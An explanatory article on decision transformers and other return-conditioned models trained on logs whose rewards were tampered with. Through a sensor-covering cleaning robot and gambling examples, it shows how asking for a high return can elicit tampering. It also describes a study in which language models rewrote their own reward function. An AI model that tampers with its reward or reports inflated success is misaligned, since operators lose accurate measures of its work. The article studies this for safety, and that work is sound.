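# Return-conditioned sequence models trained on logs with tampered returns

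## What is a return-conditioned sequence model, and what is a tampered return?

A return-conditioned sequence model is a machine-learning system that learns to act from records of past behaviour. Each record shows what an earlier system or person did, step by step, and a score for the result. The model learns to predict which action they took, given the situation they were in and the score they later received. At deployment, an operator enters the score they want, and the model produces the kind of actions that preceded such scores in the records. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known example.

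Some of the scores in the records may be false. If the earlier system raised its score by interfering with how it was measured, the records show that interference alongside a high score. A model trained on those records may then interfere when an operator asks for a high score, even though it never interfered with anything during training.

The term "return" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions bring reward. At each step, the environment is in some state (for a robot, its position and what lies around it). The system takes an action, and a reward function assigns the outcome a number, the reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each state. In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, observes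 the rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase the return.

In offline learning, the learner cannot try actions itself. It must form its policy entirely from a log, which is a fixed set of recorded episodes. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the actions in the log, and it can be a mixture of sources, such as several generations of software, human operators and random movement. According to *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), a study of these methods in environments with an element of chance, the main difficulty of the offline setting is that the learner cannot collect more data to reduce its uncertainty.

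### How the decision transformer trains

Chen and colleagues built on GPT, a neural network architecture for text that predicts each item of a sequence from the items before it. To use it for control, they rewrite every logged episode as a sequence. The rewriting starts with the return-to-go, which is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode:

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and n is the last step. An invented episode of four steps, with a return of 6, gives these values:

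| Step | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The episode then becomes a string of tokens, the single items that the network processes. Each step contributes three tokens: the return-to-go, the state and the action. In this example, the string is 6, s₁, a₁, 4, s₂, a₂, 4, s₃, a₃, 1, s₄, a₄. It contains returns-to-go instead of rewards because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to choose actions according to the return that someone wants from the current step onward, and past rewards don't specify that return. Anyone can compute the return-to-go from a log because the episode is already over.

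A separate learned layer for each kind of token turns it into a vector of a common length (for camera images, this is a convolutional network). The network adds a second learned vector that marks the time step and is the same for all three tokens of that step. It then processes a window of the last K steps, or 3K tokens. Chen and colleagues used 30 steps for most of the Atari games they tested. A mask prevents each position from using anything later in the sequence. At the position of state s₃, for instance, the network can use the return-to-go of 4, the state itself and everything before it, but not the action a₃, which it has to predict.

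Training consists of making these predictions better. Where the actions are a finite set, such as joystick moves, the loss is

loss = − average over t of log p(aₜ | Rₜ, sₜ, earlier steps)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the action in the log. If the model gave the logged action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the sum; at a probability of 0.1 it adds about 2.3. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted action and the logged one. Chen and colleagues also tried to have the model predict states and returns, and found that this did not improve its performance.

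The loss does not weight episodes by their return. An episode that went badly is as good a training example as one that went well, because the model only has to reproduce the action that goes with the given return. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) states that a poor episode is perfect supervision for obtaining exactly that poor return. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) describes the logged actions as demonstrations for whatever outcome followed them. The training program never runs the reward function. It adds up the rewards that someone else's equipment recorded and places the sum in front of the action.

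### How it acts at deployment

The operator chooses a target return, often one that an expert would achieve, and gives it to the model with the first state. The model outputs an action, the environment carries it out, and a measured reward comes back. A short program subtracts the reward from the target, and the remainder is the return-to-go for the next step. If the target is 6 and the first reward is 2, the model receives a return-to-go of 4 at the second step. If the first reward were 0, the return-to-go would stay at 6, and the model would have to produce the sort of action that came before a remaining return of 6 in the log. This repeats until the episode ends.

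At deployment, measured rewards change the return the model conditions on but not its parameters. These rewards come from the reward process running at that time, which may differ from the one that produced the log.

The target return can make a model behave very differently from most of the episodes in its log. In one task used by Chen and colleagues, an agent moves through three rooms and earns a reward at a door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. The logged episodes came from random actions, which succeed about 3 percent of the time. After training on 10,000 such episodes, a decision transformer with a target of success reached the door with the key in 94.6 percent of attempts. Behaviour cloning, which learns to predict the logged actions without using returns, succeeded in 1.6 percent of attempts after training on the same data. The rewards in this task were correct,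 and the result shows that behaviour that is rare in a log can become the model's usual behaviour when an operator asks for the return that went with it.

In 2021, the decision transformer matched or beat most offline methods on the standard benchmarks, which were Atari games and simulated walking robots. Emmons and colleagues soon got comparable results from a two-layer network without a transformer. Most of those benchmarks were deterministic or nearly so, and later work on chance showed that this favours return-conditioned models.

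### The same idea under other names

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed that the learner should take rewards as inputs rather than predict them, as learners usually do. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned this into a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm follows commands to obtain a given return within a given number of steps. Emmons and colleagues coined the name reinforcement learning via supervised learning (RvS) for the whole family, including versions in which the operator specifies a goal state instead of a return.

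The one substantive difference between the upside-down agents of 2019 and a decision transformer trained on a fixed log is that the agents took some of the actions they learned from, while the transformer took none. During training, the agents collected new episodes by issuing commands to themselves and added those episodes to their data.

The term "reward-conditioned" also has a newer sense. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) uses it for agents that receive a description of the reward function as input, rather than a desired return.

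### Reward tampering

So far the log has been accurate. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of how it can be inaccurate. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the reward process actually outputs. That process consists of physical equipment and running code: an implemented reward function, the sensors that feed it, and often a channel through which people can update it. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by the agent on this process that weakens or breaks the connection between the observed reward and the intended task.

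A system can tamper with its reward function or with the function's inputs. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could in principle tamper with the reward function by using this bug to give itself a higher score. As an example of tampering with inputs, Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and so stops driving. The reward function is unchanged and computes correctly from a false position. When rewards are logged, a system that can write to the log file can also tamper with the recorded rewards.

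A small grid world from the same paper shows how far the two rewards can diverge. The agent can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, so the intended reward at each step is +1 for each diamond in the area and −1 for each rock. Two floor tiles set the observed reward per diamond and per rock, and standing on a tile flips its value between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and then pushes all three objects into the goal area. The observed reward is then 3 at every step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Over ten such steps, the observed rewards total 30 and the intended rewards total −10.

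The recorded return of an episode is the sum of the rewards in the log. The true return is the sum of the rewards that the intended reward function would have given for what happened in the episode. The two are equal in an honest episode. In a tampered episode, reward tampering has changed the recorded return, usually upwards, since an agent that seeks reward has little reason to lower it.

Two other things can make the recorded return differ from the true one without tampering. The first is reward gaming. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses this term for exploiting a mistake in the reward function, as opposed to interfering with the process that computes the reward. A well-known case is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting bonus items and ignores the race track. The designers had written a function that rewarded bonus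 items, and nobody interfered with the scoring. According to the paper, the remedies may differ too. Gaming is addressed by improving the reward function, whereas tampering may call for stronger protection of the software and hardware around it.

The other is an accidental recording error. Suppose a network fault makes a logging program write the rewards of one episode twice, so the file shows double the return. That return is false, but it doesn't count as tampered under Everitt and colleagues' definition, which requires the agent to have influenced it. If someone repeated the actions of that episode, the log would very probably show an ordinary return, because those actions didn't cause the fault. Repeating the trick with the floor tiles would bring the same false reward again, because the trick itself produces it.

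Gaming and tampering are harder to distinguish from each other than either is from accident. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking, which means doing well on a flawed reward at the expense of the intended one. It calls the distinction between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise" because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering, provided that the state it evaluates includes the tampering's effects. An agent that still gets more reward by tampering is then exploiting a gap in the reward function, as it would in gaming. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering in their introduction, but a later section describes interference with the inputs as a kind of gaming.

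One workable way to tell gaming from tampering in a log is to imagine running the reward function, exactly as the designers wrote it, on an accurate account of the episode. The boat would get its high score again, so that is gaming. The self-driving car would not, because an accurate account puts it somewhere along the road. One might also recompute rewards this way to correct a log before training. This can remove the car's false reward but would leave the boat's in place.

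It is uncertain how often real logs contain tampering. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that reinforcement learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were each easier to game than the last, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which no task had trained them to do. The rate was below one percent in the test environments. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts this as weak positive evidence, partly because such a training sequence may not arise naturally. Even so low a rate is not very reassuring for return-conditioned learning, because the episodes with the key made up only about 3 percent of their log.

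### What the usual explanation leaves open

Everitt and colleagues explain that an agent that maximises observed reward has a reason to tamper whenever tampering raises that reward. They call this an instrumental goal, meaning that the agent seeks it only as a means to reward. The explanation fits whatever system produced the log, but not a decision transformer trained on the log afterwards, because the transformer minimises prediction error and a higher reward would not reduce that error. Everitt and colleagues modelled online learning. They expected many of their results to carry over to offline training in some form, but left the details for further work.

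Chen and colleagues warn at the end of their paper that "reward design by nefarious actors" could lead to unintended behaviour, because their model acts by conditioning on desired returns. They had in mind outsiders who supply bad data on purpose, but an agent that tampers with its own rewards produces much the same kind of data without anyone planning it.

The central question is how tampering could affect the policy of a learner that took none of the logged actions and receives no reward in training. The reward process appears in the training data only as the return-to-go before each action. In a tampered episode that number is false, but the model still learns to predict the action from it.

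## Why would asking for a high return bring out tampering?

If most logged episodes with a given recorded return involved tampering, a well-trained return-conditioned model will usually tamper when an operator enters that return as the target. How often it tampers follows from the training loss and a basic rule of probability.

### What a perfectly trained model learns

Take all the steps in a log at which the state was s and the return-to-go was R. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and the behaviour policy took action a at 10 of these steps and something else at the other 990. If the model gives a the probability p, these steps add

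−10 log p − 990 log (1 − p)

to the loss before averaging. This sum is smallest at p = 0.01, which is the frequency of a among the 1,000 steps. The same holds for every other combination of state and return, so a model with unlimited data and capacity matches the frequencies in the log everywhere. (With continuous actions and a squared-distance loss, it learns the average logged action instead. If half the episodes swerved left and half swerved right, that average is to drive straight ahead.)

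In symbols, the model learns P(a | s, R), the probability that the behaviour policy took action a in state s, given that the return R followed. Bayes' rule breaks this into three simpler quantities:

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

P(a | s) is the behaviour policy's probability of taking action a in s. P(R | s, a) is how often return R followed when the policy took a in s, and P(R | s) is how often R followed whatever action it took there. For a decision transformer, s stands for everything the network can use at that step, including earlier states and actions. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula from the loss and describes the result as a reweighting of the logged behaviour.

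The weight is the ratio P(R | s, a) / P(R | s). If return R was three times as common after action a as it was overall in state s, the model takes that action three times as often as the behaviour policy did. The ratio is the same whether the action earned the return or falsified it.

### The share of tampered episodes at a given return

The same reasoning works for whole episodes. Let q be the base rate of tampering, meaning the fraction of all logged episodes that are tampered. Let t(R) be the fraction of tampered episodes that record the return R, and h(R) the fraction of honest episodes that record it. A log of N episodes then contains N × q × t(R) tampered episodes with that return and N × (1 − q) × h(R) honest ones. The tampered share is

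P(tampered | R) = q t(R) / [q t(R) + (1 − q) h(R)]

The formula is easier to read as odds:

tampered : honest, at return R = q / (1 − q) × t(R) / h(R)

If a return is equally common in tampered and honest episodes, the tampered share at that return is the base rate, q. If it is ten times as common in tampered episodes, the odds that an episode with that return was tampered with are ten times the base-rate odds. If no honest episode recorded it, the tampered share is 100 percent, however small q is.

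When tampering depends on a single choice at the start of an episode, this share is also the probability that a perfectly trained model tampers at target R. The probability is the same when tampering takes several actions in a row, as long as the environment is deterministic. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that in such an environment, a policy that imitates the actions of successful episodes passes through the same states as those episodes.

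### The cleaning robot's log

For example, a robot might have to clean a floor of 20 dirty tiles. Every episode starts at a charging dock with a scrap of cloth beside it. The robot crosses the tiles one by one, either scrubbing each tile or just driving over it. Its battery holds enough charge to scrub ten tiles. After each tile, a dirt sensor on the robot checks the floor, and the reward is 1 if it detects no dirt and 0 otherwise. The intended reward is 1 for each tile the robot actually cleans.

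At the dock, the robot can also pull the cloth over its sensor. A covered sensor detects no dirt, so every tile then brings a reward of 1.

The log holds 9,900 honest episodes and 100 tampered ones. Of the honest episodes, 990 record a return of 10, 900 record 2, and the rest record other values below 10. In every tampered episode, the robot covers its sensor with a cloth, scrubs the first two tiles and drives over the rest, for a true return of 2. Ninety of these episodes record a return of 20. In the other ten, the cloth falls off after the tenth tile, and the recorded return is 10.

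| Recorded return | Honest episodes | Tampered episodes | Tampered share | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 2 |
| 10 | 990 | 10 | 1% | 9.92 |
| 2 | 900 | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| Other values below 10 | 8,010 | 0 | 0% | Same as recorded |

A model that ignores returns and copies the log covers its sensor in 1 percent of episodes, because 100 of the 10,000 episodes are tampered. Asking for a return of 10 doesn't change that rate, because one tenth of the tampered episodes and one tenth of the honest ones record 10. Of the 1,000 episodes that record 10, ten are tampered.

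At a target of 20 the rate is 100 percent. The formula for single actions gives the same answer. The behaviour policy covers the sensor at the dock with probability 0.01, a return of 20 follows covering with probability 0.9, and a return of 20 follows in 0.009 of all episodes:

0.01 × 0.9 / 0.009 = 1

The operator's request has made covering 100 times as likely as it was in the log.

The expected true return is (990 × 10 + 10 × 2) / 1,000 = 9.92 at a target of 10, but only 2 at a target of 20. Doubling the target therefore reduces the amount of cleaning by about four fifths, to no more than a target of 2 would have produced without tampering.

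Making tampering rarer would not change the result at 20. If only 10 of the 10,000 episodes were tampered and nine of them recorded 20, the tampered share at that return would still be 100 percent. A real network would have fewer examples to learn from, though. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how much return a model can lose through imperfect training, and this limit grows in inverse proportion to the fraction of the log that has the requested return. In the original log, that fraction is 0.1 for a return of 10 and 0.009 for a return of 20, so the limit is about eleven times higher at 20. This is the worst case, and actual training can go much better, as it did for Chen and colleagues in the key-and-door task, where successful episodes were also rare.

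### One deployment at a target of 20

Suppose an operator enters a target of 20, and the deployed robot's sensor is as exposed as it was in the log. The return-to-go at the dock is 20. In every logged episode with that value, the robot covered the sensor, so the model does too. Covering it brings no reward, so the return-to-go is still 20 at the first tile. The model scrubs that tile and the next, as the robot did in those episodes, and the return-to-go falls to 19 and then to 18. It drives over the third tile without scrubbing. The covered sensor detects no dirt, so the reward is 1 and the return-to-go falls to 17.

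This continues until the return-to-go reaches 0 after the last tile. At every step, the network's input matches one from the 90 logged episodes. The measured return is 20, but the true return is 2. An operator who compares the measured return with the target sees an exact match, except in the one run in ten when the cloth falls off.

A theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues gives conditions under which a return-conditioned model obtains the requested return. That return has to occur in the log, the environment has to be nearly deterministic, and the return-to-go has to fall by each reward as it arrives. The theorem applies to whatever rewards the reward process outputs, including false ones. If covering the sensor worked every time, these conditions would guarantee that the model reached the false return of 20.

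Now suppose engineers have put a grille over the deployed sensor so that the cloth cannot block it. The dock looks the same and the return-to-go is again 20, so the network receives the same input and the robot still pulls at the cloth. The robot really scrubs the first two tiles, so nothing changes there. At the third, it drives over the dirt and the sensor detects the dirt.

| Point in the episode | Tiles left | Return-to-go, exposed sensor | Return-to-go, protected sensor |
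|---|---|---|---|
| At the dock | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Before tile 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Before tile 2 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Before tile 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Before tile 4 | 17 | 17 | 18 |

Before the fourth tile, the return-to-go is 18 and 17 tiles remain. Each tile brings at most 1, so no logged episode can contain this combination. The conditioning formula is undefined here because it divides by P(R | s), which is zero. The network still outputs an action, but training did not determine which. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the training objective does not constrain a policy's behaviour when the target is far above every return in the data, and the same applies to a return-to-go that becomes impossible partway through an episode.

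The robot might keep driving over tiles, since that is what followed covering in the log. It might also pull at the cloth again or start to scrub. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that performance can drop sharply when the requested return is higher than any in the data, so there is little reason to expect the robot to recover by cleaning well.

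*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) proposes a model that predicts the return-to-go from the history so far, instead of subtracting each reward from a fixed target. This can keep the return-to-go closer to values from the log. In the robot example, the prediction could replace the impossible 18 with a more realistic value, but only after the robot had tried to cover its sensor.

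The history can also mislead the model if the log mixes robots with exposed and protected sensors. Suppose the logged software could detect which kind it had and covered only exposed sensors, but the recorded states do not show the difference. Because covering always indicates an exposed sensor in that log, a model that has just pulled at the cloth will choose its next actions as if its sensor were exposed, even if it is not. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this kind of error a delusion, in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task. It occurs when a hidden factor influenced both the logged actions and what followed them.

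### Why the model needs no wish for reward

None of this requires the model to prefer a high return to a low one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a decision transformer doesn't learn a value function (an estimate of how much reward will follow from a state), and describes the method as closer to conditional behaviour cloning.

If every return in the log were multiplied by −1 before training, the model would cover its sensor at a target of −20, the lowest number in the log, and clean well at −10. If colours replaced the returns and only the 90 episodes were labelled "blue", a model trained on those labels would cover its sensor whenever an operator entered "blue".

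A planner that maximised measured reward would behave differently from the return-conditioned model. It would cover an exposed sensor in every episode, whatever target return an operator entered, because covering brings an average recorded return of (90 × 20 + 10 × 10) / 100 = 19 in the log and honest cleaning never brings more than 10. The return-conditioned model covers the sensor in 1 percent of episodes at a target of 10 and never at a target of 2. If the sensor had a grille, a planner that could predict the grille's effect would scrub tiles, but the return-conditioned model would still pull at the cloth.

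One might object that this kind of training amounts to optimising reward, and Russo makes the objection precise. He studies policies that imitate only the successful episodes in a log, and he places decision transformers in the same family. He proves that such imitation exactly solves the problem of finding, among all policies within a certain distance of the behaviour policy, the one that most improves the success rate to a first approximation. The data determine that distance.

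In the robot's log, let success mean a recorded return of 20. The success rate was 0.009 under the behaviour policy, and it is 0.9 for a robot that always covers its sensor. The relative improvement is

(0.9 − 0.009) / 0.009 = 99

Russo measures the distance between the two policies by taking, for each action, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, subtracting 1, squaring the result, and averaging over the actions as the behaviour policy took them. Covering went from 0.01 to 1, and not covering from 0.99 to 0:

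0.01 × (100 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0 − 1)² = 98.01 + 0.99 = 99

The two numbers are equal, and Russo proves that they always are. He calls the method conservative because the policy never moves further than its success rate improves. But the method can still make a rare action 100 times as likely when that action is the only way to reach a recorded return.

The improvement is in the rate of recorded success. Russo notes that performance on the true objective can fall if the success label measures something else, and that the outcome depends on how well the two agree across actions. They agree very poorly in the robot's log, because covering the sensor is the only way to record 20 but the worse choice for cleaning, provided that the average honest episode cleans more than two tiles. Russo suggests that developers estimate improvement from the distance between the policies, since this requires no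 new trials. On this log, the estimated improvement would be very large.

So conditioning on a high return in a sense optimises for that return, by selecting among logged episodes. This doesn't imply that the trained network represents reward as something to pursue.

### What the argument assumes

Besides good training, the predicted rate of 100 percent depends on three assumptions:

1. The log contains the actions that carried out the tampering.
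2. The model meets states at deployment that resemble those in which the tampering took place.
3. The model's choice of action depends on the return token.

Existing models often fail to meet the third assumption. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several variants of the decision transformer on simulated robots. They ran each model 30 times at each of several target returns and compared the average return with the target. The gaps were large throughout, and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the behaviour hardly changed with the target. A cleaning robot that ignored the return token like this would cover its sensor in 1 percent of episodes at every target, including a target of 20.

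Controlling the model with a target of 20 is also likely to be difficult, because 20 is the highest return in the robot's log and fewer than 1 percent of the episodes have it. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that the target is an especially unreliable signal where the log has few examples or near the edge of the range of logged returns.

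However, the robot decides at the dock, where all episodes look alike and the return is the only input that distinguishes them. A running robot's recent movements, by contrast, may already show how well the episode is going, so the return would add little. If the network ignores the return at the dock, the choice between covering and not covering adds an average of 0.056 to the loss at that step. If the network uses it, the average falls to 0.0056, because the choice is uncertain only in the tenth of the log that records 10. Training therefore favours using the return, although the gain is small compared with everything else the network has to learn. The key-and-door task also depended on an early choice that few logged episodes got right, and there the model did respond to the target. It is therefore reasonable to expect strong tampering at 20 for the robot, but less so if tampering consisted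 of many small adjustments spread over an episode.

Several research groups are trying to make these models follow the target more closely. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) aims to minimise the difference between the target and the return the model obtains. Yang and Zhang add a second network that estimates the future reward of each action, and train the model so that a higher target leads to actions with higher estimates. Pei and colleagues generate several candidate actions and choose the one whose estimated value is closest to the target. If the estimates come from tampered rewards, covering the sensor has an estimated value of about 19. All three methods would then make the robot more likely to cover its sensor at a target of 20, because covering it brings the measured return close to the target.

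The assumption about similar states is easier to satisfy, but it can also fail. A robot in another building may have no cloth beside its dock. Whether it would use a towel instead depends on how the network generalises, which the formula doesn't describe. Even in the original building, the model soon enters states that were rare in training, because the sensor is covered in 1 percent of the logged episodes but in every episode run with a target of 20. What the model does after covering the sensor therefore depends on what it learned from 100 episodes, and its errors in those states matter more than they did during training.

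If the log contains no tampering actions, P(a | s) is zero for each of them, and conditioning on a return in the log cannot raise their probability. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* makes a cautious safety argument from this. If the people who demonstrated a task never knocked over a vase, a model trained on their episodes is unlikely to knock one over, even if the objective would reward it. The essay extends the point to reward hacking. The argument does not cover target returns beyond those in the log, where the network has to extrapolate, or logs that contain the false rewards but not the actions that caused them. The essay also notes that the protection can wear off when a model collects its own episodes and trains on them. If the model finds a way to tamper then, the log will include both the tampering and the return it produced.

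## What if the tampering was unreliable, or was not among the recorded actions?

In the robot's log so far, tampering nearly always worked, and every step of it was a recorded action. In other logs, a recorded action may falsify the reward only now and then, or the false reward may come from somewhere else, such as another program, a person or a fault. If a recorded action caused the false reward, a return-conditioned model can imitate that action, but otherwise it can only copy whatever the robot was doing at the time.

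### When most attempts fail

Suppose the cloth is stiff and hard to pull. In a new log of 10,000 episodes, the robot tries to cover its sensor in 1,000 of them. In 90 of these it succeeds, then scrubs two tiles, drives over the rest and records 20, as before. In the other 910, the cloth jams its wheels, so the robot never leaves the dock and records 0. The remaining 9,000 episodes are ordinary cleaning runs that record between 1 and 10, and 900 of them record 10.

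Only attempts ever record 20, so a target of 20 elicits an attempt every time, as it did with the original log. The model repeats the attempt, but the cloth jams as often as it did before. The average recorded return of an attempt is

(90 × 20 + 910 × 0) / 1,000 = 1.8

and the average true return is only 0.18, because the robot cleans two tiles when it succeeds and none when it fails. A target of 10 would have produced ten clean tiles every time.

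Exactly 90 episodes record 20 in this log, as in the earlier one, so an operator who looked only at the high returns could not tell the two logs apart. The 910 episodes that record 0 show that attempts usually fail, but they do not affect a perfectly trained model's choice at a target of 20. (A target of 0 would also elicit an attempt every time, since no cleaning run records 0.) Russo explains the general problem: the successful episodes combine certain actions with lucky draws from the environment, and a model that imitates the actions cannot re-create the luck.

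### The gambling example

Paster, McIlraith and Ba built a small gambling environment to show this effect in *You Can't Count on Luck*. The player chooses once among three actions:

- a large bet, which pays 5 or loses 15 with equal probability, for an average of −5;
- a small bet, which pays 1 or loses 6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5;
- a safe action, which always pays 1.

The log comes from a player who chose at random. A model that has learned the log's frequencies behaves as follows:

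| Target return | What the model does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Large bet | −5 |
| 1 | Small bet in a third of plays, safe action in the rest | −0.17 |
| −6 | Small bet | −2.5 |
| −15 | Large bet | −5 |

The safe action always earns 1, but no target makes the model always choose it. At a target of 1, the model learns from all the safe plays and from the half of the small bets that won. The small bets that lost have a different return, so they are missing from the data for this target. More data would not help, because the proportions would be the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that conditioning on a high return in a random environment favours actions with a high upper tail instead of a high average.

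Pulling at the stiff cloth is a bet of this kind, except that the high return it occasionally produces is false. A nearly deterministic environment does not by itself prevent the problem, although near-determinism is one of the conditions in the theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, because an environment in which tampering almost always fails is also nearly deterministic. They give an example with two actions that are equally common in the log. One action always pays 0.99, while the other pays 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. A model given a target of 1 picks the second action every time and receives an average of 0.01.

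Their theorem limits how far a perfectly trained model can fall short of its target:

target − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest probability, at any step, that the environment departs from its usual response, α is the fraction of the log with the target return, and H is the number of steps. For the stiff cloth, ε is 0.09 and α is 0.009, so ε/α is 10. If better protection let only one attempt in 1,000 succeed, ε would be 0.001, but α would fall to 0.0001 and the ratio would still be 10. As with the original log, a perfectly trained model given a target of 20 would be no less likely to try tampering if tampering succeeded less often.

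### How ESPER removes luck from the returns

Paster and colleagues propose a remedy called ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations). It groups similar episodes into clusters and replaces each episode's return with its cluster's average. In the gambling example, the natural clusters are the three actions, with average returns of −5, −2.5 and 1. A model trained on these averages takes the safe action whenever the target is 1.

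The difficult part is to find clusters that reflect what the player did and not how lucky the player was. ESPER trains three networks for this. One reads an episode's states and actions and assigns a cluster. Another predicts each action from the state and the cluster, and a third predicts the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. The clustering network minimises

loss = − β₁ log p(action | state, cluster) + β₂ log p(next state | history, action, cluster)

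where β₁ and β₂ are weights that the developer chooses. The first term rewards clusters that help to predict actions. The second has the opposite sign, so it penalises clusters that help to predict what the environment does next. Without the first term, the network could put every episode in one cluster.

Suppose the clustering network put successful and failed attempts with the stiff cloth in separate clusters. The cluster would then reveal, before the robot pulled, whether the cloth was going to jam. The error in predicting the next state at that point would fall from an average of about 0.30 to 0, which would increase the clustering network's loss. Its loss is lower when it keeps all 1,000 attempts together. Another network then estimates the average return of each cluster, which is 1.8 for the attempts and 10 for the runs with ten clean tiles. An ordinary return-conditioned model is then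 trained on these estimates as the new labels. The highest label in the log is now 10, and conditioning the model on it produces honest cleaning.

In the gambling environment, ESPER's best average was 1.0, against −0.02 for a decision transformer trained on the original returns. A Connect Four experiment in the same paper resembles the cloth more closely. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20 percent chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the log comes from a nearly perfect player, and half from a player that only stacks pieces in that column and wins quickly if the opponent fails to block. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the decision transformer averaged 0.8 at its best target return and ESPER averaged 0.99. With a simpler network in place of the transformer, the averages were 0.24 and 0.99. Nobody tampered with a reward in these games, but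 the logs mix sound play with a trick that sometimes works, and ESPER separated the two.

Methods that estimate the average return of each action avoid the problem in another way. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared decision transformers with behaviour cloning and conservative Q-learning, which learns cautious estimates of average return. Conservative Q-learning did best where randomness was high and the data were poor. Its estimates would also count against trying the stiff cloth, because an attempt returns 1.8 on average.

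### Why reliable tampering keeps its high label

Averaging helps against the stiff cloth because most attempts to put it on fail. If the cloth went on every time and stayed on, every episode in the cluster would record 20, and the average would be 20 too. Paster and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment the best clustering gives each episode its own cluster and its original return, so ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. They present this as an advantage, and it is one when the recorded returns are true.

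The table compares the labels for different versions of the cloth with those for honest cleaning. It assumes that the clustering works perfectly.

| Logged behaviour | Recorded return | ESPER label | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubs ten tiles | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stiff cloth, 9% of attempts succeed | 20 or 0 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Original cloth, falls off in one run in ten | 20 or 10 | 19 | 2 |
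| Cloth that always stays on | 20 | 20 | 2 |

If a fraction p of tampering attempts succeed and the rest record 0, ESPER labels all of them 20p. That is higher than the best honest runs' label of 10 when p is above one half. ESPER therefore protects least against a system that is good at tampering.

Even the label of 1.8 is ten times the average true return of an attempt. Averaging removes random error but not a consistent upward bias. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) points out that most reinforcement learning methods allow for noisy rewards, but corrupted rewards are harder to handle because they may not be right even on average. The stiff cloth's label is low enough to be harmless at a target of 10, but an operator who asked for 1.8 would still get attempts. A target of 2 might also produce a few, since a network may treat 1.8 and 2 alike.

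*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) points out that ESPER does not account for randomness in the rewards themselves. This weakness matters particularly for tampering. ESPER's clustering network is penalized for revealing the next state, but not for revealing the next reward. A jammed wheel shows up in the robot's position, so the penalty applies. If the robot instead tried to alter a stored score, and the log's states showed no sign of whether this had worked, the penalty would not stop the clusters from revealing the outcome. Small differences in what the robot did afterwards could then put successful attempts in clusters of their own, with labels near 20.

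Yang and colleagues propose a method in which the label must contain no information about the next state or reward beyond what the history and action already provide. This should group lucky and unlucky attempts under the same label. At deployment, however, their program samples many labels and uses the one with the highest estimated return. On a log with reliable tampering, that would be the label for covering the sensor, even if no operator had asked for a return of 20.

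### When the cause was not a recorded action

Suppose instead that the robot has no cloth, but a technician sometimes swaps its sensor for a dummy that always reports a clean floor. The swap happens in 90 of the 10,000 episodes and does not appear in the log. In those 90, the robot is running an old program that scrubs two tiles and drives over the rest, so the true return is 2, but the recorded return is 20. In another 900 episodes, the robot behaves the same way with the real sensor, and the recorded return is 2.

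A target of 20 now makes the robot scrub two tiles and drive over the others. It leaves its sensor alone, because no logged action interfered with one. The floor ends up as dirty as it did with the cloth, but an operator has a much better chance of noticing. With the real sensor back in place, the measured return is about 2 instead of 20, provided that the robot goes on as it did in the log. (After the third tile, its return-to-go becomes impossible, as it did with the grille, so this is not certain.)

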